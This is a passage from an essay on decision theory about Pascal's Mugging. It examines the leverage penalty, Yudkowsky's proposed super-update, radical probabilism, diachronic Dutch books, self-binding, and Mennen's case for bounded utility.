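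Ortoleva admits that it looks irrational for an agent to ignore priors it considers possible, but suggests that working out a model's consequences takes effort, and that people who consider too many complicated models may predict worse because they fit them too closely to past data. This is close to Yudkowsky's appeal to limited computing power. The justification is stronger for an investor than for the Mugger's target, who only has to notice that B exists and that N is very large.

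The model rests on an axiom about cycles in what the agent would become certain of. For example, suppose that learning A₁ would make the agent certain of A₂, learning A₂ would make it certain of A₃, and learning A₃ would make it certain of A₁. The axiom says that the agent must then have the same preferences after learning any of the three. Ortoleva proves that an agent with otherwise standard preferences satisfies this axiom exactly when its behavior fits the model. An agent can therefore depart from Bayes's rule in a disciplined way.

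The choice of a new prior depends heavily on the weights. If every possible prior had the same weight, all the priors that made E certain would tie for the highest score, and there are always many of those. Ortoleva points out that without a rule that the winner must be unique, the model would fit almost any behavior. An agent that revises its prior after seeing the sky open and burn faces the same danger, because it can always invent a prior that made this event certain.

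### Updates that the agent cannot plan

In *Radical Probabilism*, Abram Demski (2020), a researcher on the theory of rational agents, quotes Yudkowsky's passage about 10^−100 and 10^10 and offers a theory on which such super-updates can be rational. The theory comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who denied that all rational changes of belief have to be conditionalizations.

Conditionalization follows from assuming that an agent changes its mind only because it has observed something, that it becomes certain of whatever it observes, and that observing E leaves its conditional credences given E unchanged (rigidity). Together, these assumptions imply that the agent's new credence in a hypothesis H after observing E must equal its old credence in H given E. Jeffrey dropped these assumptions and kept only the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability at any one time.

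Dropping only the assumption that observations are certain gives a mild generalization of conditioning, which philosophers call Jeffrey conditioning. It still relies on rigidity. Suppose the agent glimpses a blue flash above the rooftops and is 40% sure that the sky opened. It would give the man a 10% chance of having strange powers if it were certain that the sky had opened, and practically no chance if it were certain that the sky hadn't. Its new credence that he has strange powers should then be 0.4 × 10%, or about 4%.

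Giving up rigidity allows much bigger changes. In Demski's example, someone might say that if little green men landed in the yard, they would conclude that they were hallucinating. They can carry out that plan by conditionalizing. But if asked what they would think if they saw a convincing proof of a famous conjecture they believed to be false, they might say they wouldn't know until they had studied it. Demski calls this second kind of change a fluid update. The original Muggle conditionalizes on the hole in the sky, as the person would with the green men, whereas Yudkowsky makes a fluid update.

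Demski allows fluid updates mainly because thinking for longer can improve a belief without any new observation, as in the lemma example. He also gives everyday cases. If you notice that you have often been overconfident about a certain kind of question, you may lower your confidence in your present answer. A run of surprises may make you distrust a theory before you have a better one. Both are hard to describe as conditionalization on a list of hypotheses.

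An agent also has reason to want this freedom when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose you are sure that a coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and you give the two hypotheses even odds, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favor of two-thirds, and each tail halves them. If you conditionalize, the odds will keep moving away from even and returning, without ever settling. Demski thinks a rational agent should notice this pattern and give each flip less weight. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, likewise show that some non-Bayesian rules can do better than Bayes's rule when the agent's models are wrong, though this doesn't show that a super-update is one of those rules.

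Radical probabilism still has constraints. An agent can't raise a probability of exactly zero, and its beliefs must eventually settle down. Its present credence must also equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. If its credence is 30% and it thinks there is an even chance that it will soon be 50%, the other possibilities must average 10%. So a surprise may change the agent's view, but the agent can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average. Demski adds that an agent need not trust every change in its own beliefs. It can trust the results of careful thought and still refuse a psychedelic pill that would alter its opinions at random.

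In Yudkowsky's scene, it is unclear whether looking at a burning sky and then listening to the Mugger is more like careful thought or more like taking the pill. The Mugger chose the display, wants the agent to pay, and is about to lecture it on how to estimate probabilities. He may be right, but an agent that lets him pick its new prior gives him influence over its later decisions as well as over the five dollars.

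Demski also shows how to measure a fluid update. He uses "virtual evidence", which means treating a change of mind as if some evidence of a given strength had caused it, even if nobody can say what the evidence was. If a metallurgist's tests favor a human origin for an ancient object by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist favors an alien origin by 2 to 1, you can combine their opinions into 2 to 1 for a human origin without knowing how either reached theirs. (Their judgments have to be independent.)

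On this measure, going from 10^−100 to even odds takes a factor of 10^100. Seeing the sky open provides a factor of 10^10, so reflection has to provide the remaining 10^90. Even a small doubt about the reasoning behind the prior can provide that much, as the calculation about mistaken priors showed. Radical probabilism allows the agent to start doubting that reasoning after the sky opens. But it also allows many other changes, so the fact that it permits a super-update is only weak support for making one.

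### When to revise, and to what

Yudkowsky calls this part of his proposal "formally a tad underspecified", which understates the problem. Building the super-update into an agent would require specifying what triggers it, what replaces the old prior, and how the agent can tell a mistake from bad luck.

The low probability of the evidence isn't enough reason to reconsider a prior. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability below 10^−9, so an agent with the threshold in the example above would have to reconsider its prior every time someone flipped a coin 30 times, even when the result wasn't shocking. It would usually keep the old prior because it had no good alternative.

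Yudkowsky's description is better: the claim must be distinctive in advance, and the evidence for it must be strong but too weak to overcome the prior. Yet a lottery can meet both conditions even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose ten billion people each hold a different ten-digit number, and an official reads out the winning number one digit at a time. The first seven digits match yours. You had written your number down in advance, its prior was 10^−10, and you now have evidence of ten million to one, so your chance of winning is one in a thousand. A thousand people are in this position, and if they all decided that they had underestimated their chances, 999 of them would be wrong.

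The ticket holders should keep their prior because it comes from counting tickets in a draw they have good reason to think is fair. Hanson's leverage penalty also comes from counting, but it assumes that the agent is a random draw from everyone who ever exists, and nobody has checked that assumption. This seems to be the best reason for treating the Mugger differently. The trigger for revising a prior therefore has to depend on how well the agent can justify that prior, as well as on the numbers. An agent should also be willing to revise the leverage penalty because of a good philosophical argument, even without shocking evidence such as the sky opening.

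The physicist and her dark energy are in some ways a better case for revision, since nobody is trying to manipulate the Muggle. But the evidence may build up over years without a single shocking moment. An agent that revises its prior only after a shocking observation would miss this, so it needs to keep track of the total evidence for claims it has dismissed.

Choosing the new prior is harder. If the agent drops the leverage penalty altogether, its expected values again fail to converge. If it exempts only the Mugger's claim, it needs a reason to treat that claim differently from everyone else's. The hole in the sky can't be that reason, since a lying Matrix Lord could have opened it too.

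Even if the agent's new credence that the Mugger will save 3↑↑↑3 people is only 1%, the offer is worth 3↑↑↑3/100 expected lives, and the agent should hand over everything it owns and borrow more if he asks. When the agent paid in proportion to the evidence, the strength of the Mugger's display limited the value of his offer. The super-update removes that limit, so the extra twenty dollars Yudkowsky would pay looks oddly small.

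Shocking evidence may mean that an agent's prior was mistaken, or only that the agent was unlucky. A test of a false hypothesis should produce evidence of 10^10 to 1 in its favor at most once in ten billion times. But if eight billion people each made one such test a day, this could happen to somebody on most days, and that person couldn't tell from the evidence alone that they had been unlucky. A record of past predictions would help with ordinary probabilities. If things that an agent calls one in a thousand happen one time in fifty, it should stop trusting its estimates. It can't check a probability of 10^−100 this way, because even one prediction every second since the Big Bang would add up to only about 4 × 10^17 predictions.

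## Whether planned revision is coherent

Yudkowsky's scene under the burning sky takes place in a thought bubble. When it pops, he and the Mugger are back in the alley under an ordinary sky, and the Mugger points out that Yudkowsky was just taking his offer seriously. The Mugger argues that, by "the method of imaginary updates", Yudkowsky must already give the offer a probability far above 1/3↑↑↑3, so he should pay now.

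The argument is a short calculation. Let H be the hypothesis that the Mugger will save his N people if the agent pays, and let E be the opening of the sky. The probability of H is at least the probability that H and E are both true, so

P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H given E).

Suppose the agent gives E a probability of 10^−9 and expects to have a credence of 0.1 in H after seeing it. If its present P(H given E) is also 0.1, then

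P(H) ≥ 10^−9 × 0.1 = 10^−10.

Five dollars given to the charity saves a thousandth of a life, so with this credence the agent should pay for any promise of more than ten million lives. If the Mugger promises a googolplex, paying is worth at least 10^(10^100 − 10) expected lives, so the original mugging succeeds without any display.

The agent can't avoid this by giving E a lower probability. To keep P(H) at 1/N while planning to raise it to 0.1 after seeing E, it would have to put the chance of seeing the sky open at no more than 10/N. The chance is far higher than that, because dreams and drugs can produce the same experience.

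The statistician I. J. Good recommended this kind of reasoning in 1950 for people who can't say what their priors are, and called it the device of imaginary results. If you don't know how probable you think it is that a certain man can read minds, you can imagine him naming random digits you have written down, and ask how many he would have to get right before you gave him even odds. If the answer is twenty, your prior is about 10^−20, because each correct digit favors mind reading by ten to one.

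When the Mugger applies the device to an agent that already has a prior, the device shows only that the prior and the agent's imagined reaction are inconsistent. The agent could change either one. It could raise the prior and pay, or it could decide that believing the Mugger would be a mistake even if the sky were burning, which would make it the original Muggle again. People's guesses about how they would react to a miracle aren't obviously more reliable than Hanson's counting argument.

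### Evidence that has to be shown

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky keeps both his prior and his plan to revise it. He agrees that this is logically incoherent but says it is acceptable here. When the Mugger complains that this sounds like an excuse for anything, Yudkowsky answers that it follows specifically from having limited computing power. He will make a super-update only if the Mugger really shows him the evidence, and says "you can't just ask me to imagine it."

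The factor P(E) in the calculation already accounts for the difference between real and imagined evidence. Someone who is practically certain that 2^61 − 1 is prime can say they would change their mind if they saw two smaller whole numbers that multiply to it. They needn't have much doubt now, because they see practically no chance of anyone producing such numbers. The agent in the alley thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the sky will open. That reduces the expected value of the Mugger's offer by a factor of a billion, which is negligible next to a googolplex.

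Limited computing power is a good excuse for not noticing a consequence of one's beliefs, but the Mugger has just pointed this one out, and checking it takes a single multiplication. Yudkowsky sees the Mugger's inference and keeps his credence where it was, unlike the person who changed their credence in the theorem as soon as they saw the lemma.

He could reply that he knows the two numbers conflict but doesn't know which is wrong. Raising his prior would commit him to paying anyone who names a large enough number, and giving up the planned reaction would make him a Muggle. He might reasonably keep both the prior and the planned reaction while he looks for the error. That seems fair for a person who has to answer the Mugger on the spot. It is less satisfactory as the design of an AI, which is one of the uses he had in mind, because the designers would knowingly be building in a conflict.

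The Mugger's argument also has a gap. He assumes that the credence in H the agent plans to have after seeing E equals its present credence in H given E. This is true of an agent that conditionalizes. But an agent that starts at 1/N and plans a super-update has a present P(H given E) of at most 10^9/N, and will have a credence of 0.1 in H after seeing E. Its credences can still obey the laws of probability at each time.

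Radical probabilism doesn't make this plan coherent either, because the agent's present credence must still match the average of the credences it expects to have later. A one-in-a-billion chance of reaching 0.1 contributes 10^−10 to that average, so the agent's present credence must be at least that high, which leaves it open to the mugging again.

### Bets against a known plan

The standard argument against planning to depart from conditionalization uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Michael Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who used it to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. David Lewis later found a diachronic version, in which a bookie offers the bets at different times. Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis.

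The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* is easy to adapt to the alley. The bookie knows no more about the Mugger than the agent does, but he knows the agent's plan. Suppose everyone will eventually find out whether the Mugger was telling the truth. In the morning, the bookie proposes two bets:

- The agent sells him a bet that pays $10 billion if the Mugger is telling the truth. If the sky doesn't open, the bet is off and the bookie gets his money back. The agent's credence in H given E is 10^9/N, so the fair price is 10^19/N dollars, which is practically nothing.
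- The agent buys a side bet that pays $1 billion if the sky opens. At one chance in a billion, the fair price is $1.

If the sky opens, the agent revises its credence in H to 0.1. The bookie then sells it a bet that pays $10 billion if the Mugger is telling the truth, and $1 billion is now a fair price for that. Leaving out the 10^19/N dollars, the results are:

| Bet | Sky stays closed | Sky opens, Mugger is lying | Sky opens, Mugger is truthful |
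|---|---|---|---|
| Side bet on the sky | −$1 | +$999,999,999 | +$999,999,999 |
| Bet on the Mugger, sold in the morning | 0 | 0 | −$10 billion |
| Bet on the Mugger, bought after the sky opens | none | −$1 billion | +$9 billion |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

The agent's two bets on the Mugger cancel, except that it sold one for nothing and bought the other for $1 billion. Without the side bet, it would lose that $1 billion only if the sky opened. The side bet spreads the loss so that the agent loses a dollar whether or not the sky opens.

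One dollar is 10^−10 of a $10 billion stake, the same number as in the Mugger's inequality. In both cases, this number is the probability that the sky opens multiplied by the difference between the credence the agent plans to adopt if it does and the agent's present credence given that it does.

An agent might not mind losing a dollar, or might have a good reason to accept the loss, such as being paid more than a dollar to adopt the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that the bets reveal a tension in the plan, but that having such a plan isn't strictly irrational. The tension here is that the agent puts two very different prices on the same bet. The opening of the sky can't explain the difference, because the agent already assumed that the sky would open when it set the morning price.

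### Revisions the agent cannot foresee

The bookie could choose the size of the side bet only because he knew the agent would end up at 0.1. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the strategy works only against an agent that has committed in advance to a particular departure from conditionalization.

Suppose instead that the agent will listen to the Mugger and then decide what to believe. The bookie guesses that the agent will settle on 0.1 and sells it the same $1 billion side bet, but the agent settles on 0.01. The last bet now costs only $100 million, and the agent comes out $899,999,999 ahead. An agent that can't foresee its revisions is therefore safe from a guaranteed loss.

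The agent is still in a bad position. Its morning price for the bet on the Mugger was practically zero, so any significant revision has to be upward. The bookie knows this too, so he can leave out the side bet. The agent then breaks even if the sky stays closed, and loses $100 million if the sky opens and the agent revises to 0.01. It has no real prospect of a gain to offset this loss.

The bookie can also bet on what the agent will come to believe. Van Fraassen defended a principle called Reflection, which requires an agent's present credence in H, conditional on its later credence in H being r, to equal r. Suppose our agent thinks that if the sky opens, it has an even chance of revising its credence to exactly 0.1. It can buy a $1 billion side bet on that revision for 50 cents. If the bookie also makes the other two bets depend on the revision, the agent is certain to lose 50 cents.

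Rescorla objects that this works only if the bookie always knows the agent's credences. A bookie who wrongly thinks the agent has not revised will fail to sell it the last bet, and if the Mugger is lying, the agent will keep almost the whole billion. The agent may not know its own credence either, since someone staring at a hole in the sky could easily mistake fear for belief.

Rescorla argues that an agent that conditionalizes can violate Reflection without facing a sure loss, while an agent that follows some other updating rule faces a sure loss even if the bookie doesn't know its credences. In the alley, the bookie only has to look up at the sky and know the agent's rule. Rescorla leaves open whether this shows that the other rule is irrational.

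If Reflection isn't a requirement of rationality, the agent has another answer for the Mugger. People can expect to believe something later for bad reasons. If you know that a drug would convince you that you could fly, that doesn't give you a reason to believe it now. The agent could likewise say that the display and the lecture would probably convince it, and that it would then be wrong. This answer is coherent, but Yudkowsky can't give it, because he thinks revising the prior would be the sensible reaction.

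The other defense, that the agent can't foresee what it will come to believe, weakens as the agent learns more about itself. It has already learned something about its reaction from the Mugger's thought experiment. If someone wrote the super-update as an exact rule, as Ortoleva did for his agent, anyone who knew the rule could calculate the new prior in advance. So the vagueness that Yudkowsky regarded as a defect in his proposal also protects it from the bookie.

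The book also requires a list of things the agent might learn, with a planned response to each. The agent must learn exactly one item on the list. According to the encyclopedia, J. Dmitri Gallow found that if the items overlap, a bookie can exploit even an agent that conditionalizes. Gallow also suggests that some evidence may not belong to any such list. "The sky opens" and "the sky stays closed" make a good list, but a Matrix Lord's lecture on how to estimate probabilities would be hard to include in one beforehand.

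### Binding oneself to ignore the sky

A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle*, probably the researcher Carl Shulman, raised a problem that doesn't require a bookie. Before anything happens, the agent thinks it is far more likely to hallucinate an open sky, or to be fed false information, than to meet a real Matrix Lord. The commenter asked why the agent wouldn't therefore commit in advance to treating any such sight as a hallucination.

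Suppose that if the agent saw the sky open and revised its prior, it would hand over a million dollars. Its present probability of seeing the sky open is 10^−9, and nearly all of that comes from dreams, drugs and tricks. By its present credences, the freedom to revise therefore has an expected cost of

10^−9 × $1,000,000 = $0.001.

The benefit of being free to revise the prior depends on the prior itself. With both penalties and a story of a thousand bits, the chance that the Mugger is honest is about 10^−301/N, so the freedom to pay him is worth at most 10^−301 of a life. At $5,000 per life, that is 5 × 10^−298 dollars. This is far less than a tenth of a cent, so an agent that accepts its present prior should want to give up the freedom to revise it.

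The objection relies on the complexity penalty. With a leverage penalty alone, the chance that the Mugger is honest is 1/N, and the freedom to pay him is worth up to one life, or $5,000, so the agent would want to keep it.

Both agents choose the plan that looks best beforehand, which is to act later as if they had conditionalized. They only have to rule out the extra jump from 10^9/N to 0.1. Binding themselves to call every strange sight a hallucination would be unnecessary and unwise, because they would then ignore a real meteor if it looked strange enough. They would also ignore the evidence of about 10^298 to 1 that would justify paying five dollars under the combined prior.

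Yudkowsky might answer that he doesn't fully trust his prior and wants to be able to correct it if the sky opens. But if he thinks there is even one chance in a trillion that the revision would be right, the freedom to revise is worth an enormous number of lives, and by the Mugger's inequality, so is paying now. The same doubt about the penalty that gives him a reason to keep that freedom also gives him a reason to pay before the sky opens.

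In the same thread, the commenter called it "pretty unreasonable" to treat a scenario as infinitesimally likely and then jump to a measurable probability. He was discussing a world with hypercomputers, which he thought very improbable, though not cosmically so. If he is right, the original prior is mistaken, and planning to abandon it later doesn't correct it.

### Pascal and Arnauld make a plan

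*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue to examine advance planning without a leverage penalty. Pascal has just given his wallet to a mugger who promised him 10^18 days of happy life in return. He put the probability that the mugger was honest at 10^−16 and values the wallet at one day of happy life, so he thinks he has made an expected profit of 99 days. His friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is looking for people like him, and suggests that he decide now how to deal with the next one.

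Pascal agrees to choose a plan by his present expectations and to bind himself to it. At first, this doesn't change what he should do. The next mugger, whatever he looks like, will offer enough days of life to make the deal worthwhile at the probability Pascal then assigns to receiving them. So if Pascal expects to conditionalize correctly, his best plan is to accept every time.

Arnauld then asks whether Pascal can be sure of conditionalizing correctly in a dark alley. In his first example, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10^−20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his estimates are random guesses. Whatever he guesses, the true average is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger offers a 50% profit by Pascal's own estimate:

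| Pascal's estimate | Days offered | Expected days at the true average | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | about 0.75 | Refuse |
| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 7,500 | Accept |

Pascal should therefore turn down the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. He finds this bizarre, but it follows because a mugger promises more when Pascal thinks him less honest, and Pascal has probably underestimated his honesty.

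Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his original credence. More generally, he should treat his own estimate as evidence. If he estimates p, he should ask how probable honesty is given that he made that estimate, and adopt the answer, q. Arnauld replies that Pascal could also be wrong about q.

They then try a model in which Pascal can partly tell the muggers apart. The true probabilities center on 10^−16 and typically vary by two orders of magnitude in either direction, while his errors are typically three orders of magnitude. Arnauld says Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225, but the model as stated doesn't seem to give this number. Given that estimate, the median true value is about 10^−14.8, but a small chance of a much higher value raises the average to about 2.6 × 10^−12. Pascal should therefore revise his estimate slightly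 upward. He should still discount higher estimates, dividing an estimate of 10^−10 by about nine, for example.

Arnauld's main conclusion doesn't depend on these figures. However error-prone Pascal is, the discount is finite, so a mugger can always offer enough to overcome it. Allowing for errors doesn't solve the theoretical problem, though Arnauld thinks it may help with the practical problem of people who overestimate the chances of speculative charitable projects.

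Planning ahead therefore doesn't give the agent in the alley a reason to refuse. Self-binding led to refusal in the earlier case only because the agent's prior already shrank in proportion to N. Pascal's discount doesn't depend on the number of days, so the muggers can promise more days.

The agent can treat its own super-update as evidence, as Pascal does with his estimate. It must then decide how probable it is now that the Mugger is honest, given that it will someday see the sky open and revise its credence to 0.1. If this probability is about 10^9/N, the agent should plan to overrule its later self. If it is even 10^−50, and the chance of such a revision is 10^−9, then the agent's present credence in H must be at least 10^−59. A googolplex multiplied by 10^−59 is still practically a googolplex, so the agent should pay the Mugger today.

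### After the revision

Suppose the agent leaves these problems unsolved, the sky opens, and it revises its credence to 0.1. It must then do more than give the Mugger all its money, because everything it does could slightly affect whether he presses the button. If saying "please" raises the chance by one part in 10^100, saying it is worth 10^(10^100 − 100) expected lives, far more than curing every disease on Earth. The agent can no longer give any weight to its own hunger, or to the people screaming in the next street, unless they affect whether he presses the button.

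Yudkowsky's own reason for refusing the Mugger before the sky opens is to avoid this kind of domination. A super-update brings it back, so the agent would have to spend its life studying the Mugger's moods.

Now suppose that a second Mugger turns up when the agent has only five dollars left. He has no robes and opens no sky, but he promises N^2 lives, where N is the googolplex that the first one promised. If the agent gives him one chance in a trillion, his offer is worth

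10^−12 × N^2

lives, against 0.1 × N for the first. The second offer is better by a factor of N/10^11, so the agent should give its last five dollars to the man with no evidence. A third man could then outbid him by promising N^3.

The agent could stop this by applying the leverage penalty to the second Mugger, which would reduce his offer to one expected life or less. But it has already decided that this penalty was a mistake in the first Mugger's case. It could treat the two differently because only the first one opened the sky, but the first Mugger can then raise his own offer to N^2 lives for another five dollars, with the same console and green button. To refuse him because of the penalty, the agent would have to be 10% sure that he can and will save a googolplex people, and also sure, at odds of more than a googolplex to one, that he won't save more.

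## Doubts about the penalty, and bounded utility as an alternative

All these troubles begin with a credence of about 1/N, and few people are that sure of anything. Hanson's counting argument depends on the random draw, which philosophers dispute. Let d be the agent's credence that the argument is wrong and that leverage deserves no penalty. In that case the Mugger's story incurs only the complexity penalty, so

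P(H) ≥ d × 2^−K.

If d is one in a billion and the story takes a thousand bits, P(H) is at least 10^−310. Multiplying by a googolplex of lives gives at least 10^(10^100 − 310) expected lives, so the mugging works again. For the offer to be worth only one expected life, d would have to be about 10^301 in a googolplex. The agent would need to be almost as certain of a philosophical argument as it would be, given that argument, that the Mugger is lying.

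The same problem affects estimates of rare disasters. In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a calculation showing a disaster to be extremely unlikely may itself be wrong. Suppose a safety argument puts a risk at one in a trillion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious error, in which case the risk is one in a million. The overall risk is then about one in a billion, nearly all of it from the chance of an error. More checking might make an error ten or a hundred times less likely, but it could never reduce the chance to one in a googolplex.

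In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky replied to the Mugger that fallibility can't raise the probability of every claim, because the probabilities would then sum to more than 1. This is true, but keeping the sum from exceeding 1 doesn't require probabilities as small as one in a googolplex. The Mugger can tell his story in a thousand characters. With a hundred possible characters, there are 10^2000 texts of that length. An agent could give each of them a probability of 10^−2001 and still have 90% of its probability left for everything else.

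Alex Mennen, who published a criticism of the leverage penalty in December 2017, made this point by counting the hypotheses a person could ever consider. He suggested never giving an empirical hypothesis a probability below about 10^(−10^26), the figure Yudkowsky had used as a limit on the evidence a person could receive in a lifetime. An agent with that floor has to pay the Mugger to save a googolplex lives if it values every life equally. Yudkowsky's stronger reason for assigning lower probabilities is that his expected values don't converge otherwise, but that is a reason about decisions, not evidence about the Mugger.

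### The missing tag

An agent can also accept Hanson's argument completely and still have enormous leverage. The commenter who asked about self-binding, probably Carl Shulman, showed this with the world of hypercomputers and floating tags. Suppose this world has N simulated beings and ten billion people outside the machines, and is too small to contain many Boltzmann brains, so hardly anyone lacks a tag by accident.

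A random inhabitant has only a 10^10/N chance of living outside. But everyone inside sees a tag and no one outside does, so looking once and seeing no tag is enough to overcome the penalty, however large N is. The error floor that kept the Muggle in the alley from overcoming the penalty does not apply here, because under the hypothesis no simulated being ever misses its tag.

Yudkowsky at first defended this update. He reasoned that such a world is very unlikely, to a degree that depends on how complex its laws are, and that being one of its untagged inhabitants is infinitesimally unlikely. Seeing no tag therefore gives a vast likelihood ratio, and he thought the update was exactly as reasonable as that ratio.

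The commenter replied that nearly every act would then have an enormous expected value. If the laws take a thousand bits to describe, the agent assigns a probability of about 10^−301 to being outside the machines in such a world. Perhaps a kind word to an engineer raises the chance that someone will build them by one part in 10^30. With a googolplex beings at stake, the kind word has an expected value of 10^(10^100 − 331) lives.

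Yudkowsky agreed that this sounded like a problem. He hadn't considered that a finite set of axioms could give unboundedly large likelihood ratios about one's exact situation. He felt that this ought to violate Hanson's principle, but couldn't say how.

The commenter was surprised that this was news to Yudkowsky. In 2007, Michael Vassar suggested that the Mugger could threaten to create a factory farm of 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs instead of killing 3↑↑↑↑3 humans, and Yudkowsky replied that Vassar had made his brain "asplode". The pigs pose the same problem because you know you aren't one of them. If you are a random draw from a group that includes pigs, being human is overwhelming evidence that the farm will never exist. If the group contains only humans, Hanson's count doesn't limit how many pigs one person can affect.

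### The people in the next street

Another reader of *Pascal's Muggle* asked whether onlookers who see the burning sky and overhear the offer, but aren't asked for five dollars, are free to believe the Mugger. The reader imagined a few of them starting to interfere and calmer ones holding them back, because anyone who joined in would make success less likely by a factor of 3↑↑↑3.

That would be absurd, since the onlookers and the Muggle have the same evidence about the same man. A penalty based on counting avoids this. Suppose a thousand people are close enough to watch. If the Mugger is honest and N people exist, a randomly chosen person has a 1,000/N chance of being one of those witnesses, which is hardly better than 1/N when N is a googolplex. One reader replied that the case was a good argument for treating the leverage penalty as a special case of a penalty on location. Another thought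 the argument could be made without mentioning the Muggle, because the Mugger is also one person among the N.

So the onlookers should share her disbelief but ignore the reason she first gave, which was to ask who she was to have such a great impact. Her modesty would give them no reason to doubt him.

The reader who told the story of Catherine's lottery agreed that the crowd around her should trust the official exactly as much as she does, but also thought that some hypotheses might avoid the penalty. For example, the Mugger could promise 3↑↑↑3 years of happiness to a small population. Being near the decision would then no longer be rare, because so few people are involved.

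One reply is to count years of life instead of people, much as Yudkowsky counted centuries for the Earthlings. Nearly all the years in the Mugger's story then belong to the happy population after the decision, so a random year is very unlikely to be one in which somebody stands in the alley. But if those years come with a tag, or differ recognizably from ours in some other way, the hypercomputer problem returns.

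Another commenter tried to avoid the penalty with a large number of small favors. In this version, a Matrix Lord runs simulations of human civilization one after another and makes an offer to a few carefully chosen people in each. For five dollars, he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If he approaches one person in a billion, being approached isn't very improbable. Hanson's bound doesn't apply either, since nobody's fate depends on a speck of dust.

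But the specks add up. Suppose each simulation contains ten billion people, and the ten who get the offer all refuse. A later simulation then receives ten specks for every one of the googolplex simulations before it, which is far more dust than a universe could hold. If what can happen to each person has a limit, the total damage is limited too and must be divided among the refusals. On average, the ten refusals per simulation can take at most the ten billion lives in one simulation, or a billion lives each. Since one person in a billion gets the offer, an inhabitant chosen at random still has an average influence of at most one life. Hanson's reasoning therefore handles this case better than the commenter expected.

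### Mennen's criticism

Mennen thought the leverage penalty was an attempt to rescue a mistaken view about value, which he called the linear utility hypothesis. On this view, n copies of an inhabited planet are worth n times as much as one, whatever else exists. Yudkowsky relied on this when he inferred from his refusal to pay that he must give the Mugger's claim a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3. If saving N lives isn't worth N times as much as saving one, refusing to pay doesn't imply so small a probability.

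Mennen added a side bet to show that people don't really have such probabilities. After the sky opens, the Mugger says that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, then some other claim X is also true. X was fairly unlikely beforehand, and you will later be able to bet on it with somebody else. An agent whose credence in the Mugger's promise is about 10^9/3↑↑↑3 has learned almost nothing about X. Mennen expects that most people would think they had learned something, and would bet on X at good enough odds.

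He is probably right about most people, but the bet isn't a clean test. Someone who can tear open the sky might know whether X is true even if he is lying about the lives, so a bettor could take his remark about X seriously without believing the promise.

Mennen also argued that an ideal agent with linear values should not use the penalty. He favored updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its own situation. Suppose there are N copies of you. A Matrix Lord disguised as an ordinary man will approach one of them, offer no evidence, and kill the rest if that copy refuses to pay. Since all the copies follow the same policy, the outcome is the same whichever one he approaches, so the improbability of being that copy doesn't affect which policy is best.

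Readers pointed out that he had left ordinary frauds out of the calculation. If the mugger's story takes a thousand bits to describe, a policy of paying saves about 10^−301 × N lives in expectation. But a world with N copies of the agent and no Matrix Lords is much more probable. If one copy in 10^10 meets a fraud there, paying $5 each time costs 5 × 10^−10 × N dollars, enough to save 10^−13 × N lives at $5,000 each. The agent should therefore refuse, because the money could save about 10^288 times as many lives elsewhere.

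Mennen accepted this correction and wrote a sequel, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*. It adds a world with N² copies, N of whom meet honest Matrix Lords who each control N others. Paying saves N² lives in that world, which outweighs all the losses to fraud among N copies. His opponent can reply with a world where N² copies meet only frauds, and he can answer with N³ copies and more Matrix Lords. He compares the dispute to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... adds up to 0 or 1. The answer depends on where one stops, so linear value doesn't determine whether the agent should pay.

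The sequel also contains an example that is awkward for Hanson's random draw. Either one person or two people exist, with equal probability, and everyone who exists can bet on which. Each person wins $1 if there are two people and loses their stake if there is only one. Two people would win $2 between them, so the expected total gain is $1, while the expected loss is half of one person's stake. An agent who cares about the total should therefore stake anything up to $2, as would someone who accepted the self-indication assumption. That assumption removes the leverage penalty, at least in the form that the Muggle uses. So an agent that values every life equally needs the penalty to limit its expected values, but its values also give it a reason to bet as if the penalty were wrong.

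The commenter who is probably Shulman says that Hanson accepts the self-indication assumption and weights each possible world by the number of copies of his own observations in it. This multiplies the weight of a world with N copies of him by N, relative to a world where a single copy controls N people who are nothing like him. The man in the alley no longer dominates Hanson's decisions, but every other choice now has enormous stakes, because if all N copies decide alike, choosing a sandwich for lunch means choosing N sandwiches.

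Mennen also objected to linear value itself. Suppose humanity can either grow into a civilization of 10^100 happy people for certain, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. With linear value, the gamble is ten times better. Almost nobody would take it, even though a 10% chance is too large to dismiss.

One reader objected that our intuitions about large numbers are bad. People often feel no more urgency about 10,000 lives than about 1,000, and on reflection they think they should. Mennen agreed about those numbers, since both are tiny compared with the world's population and it would be odd for the value of a life to change sharply between them. But this reasoning only shows that value is roughly linear over small differences, and doesn't extend to 10^100.

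Mennen's view also explains why Yudkowsky was nervous about an agent that pays the Mugger at a probability of 10^9/3↑↑↑3. An agent with unbounded utility will pay any fixed price at any probability above zero if the prize is good enough. So if Yudkowsky thinks some probabilities are too small to justify paying five dollars whatever the prize, his utility is bounded, even though he doesn't describe it that way.

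### Defending the dogmatic prior

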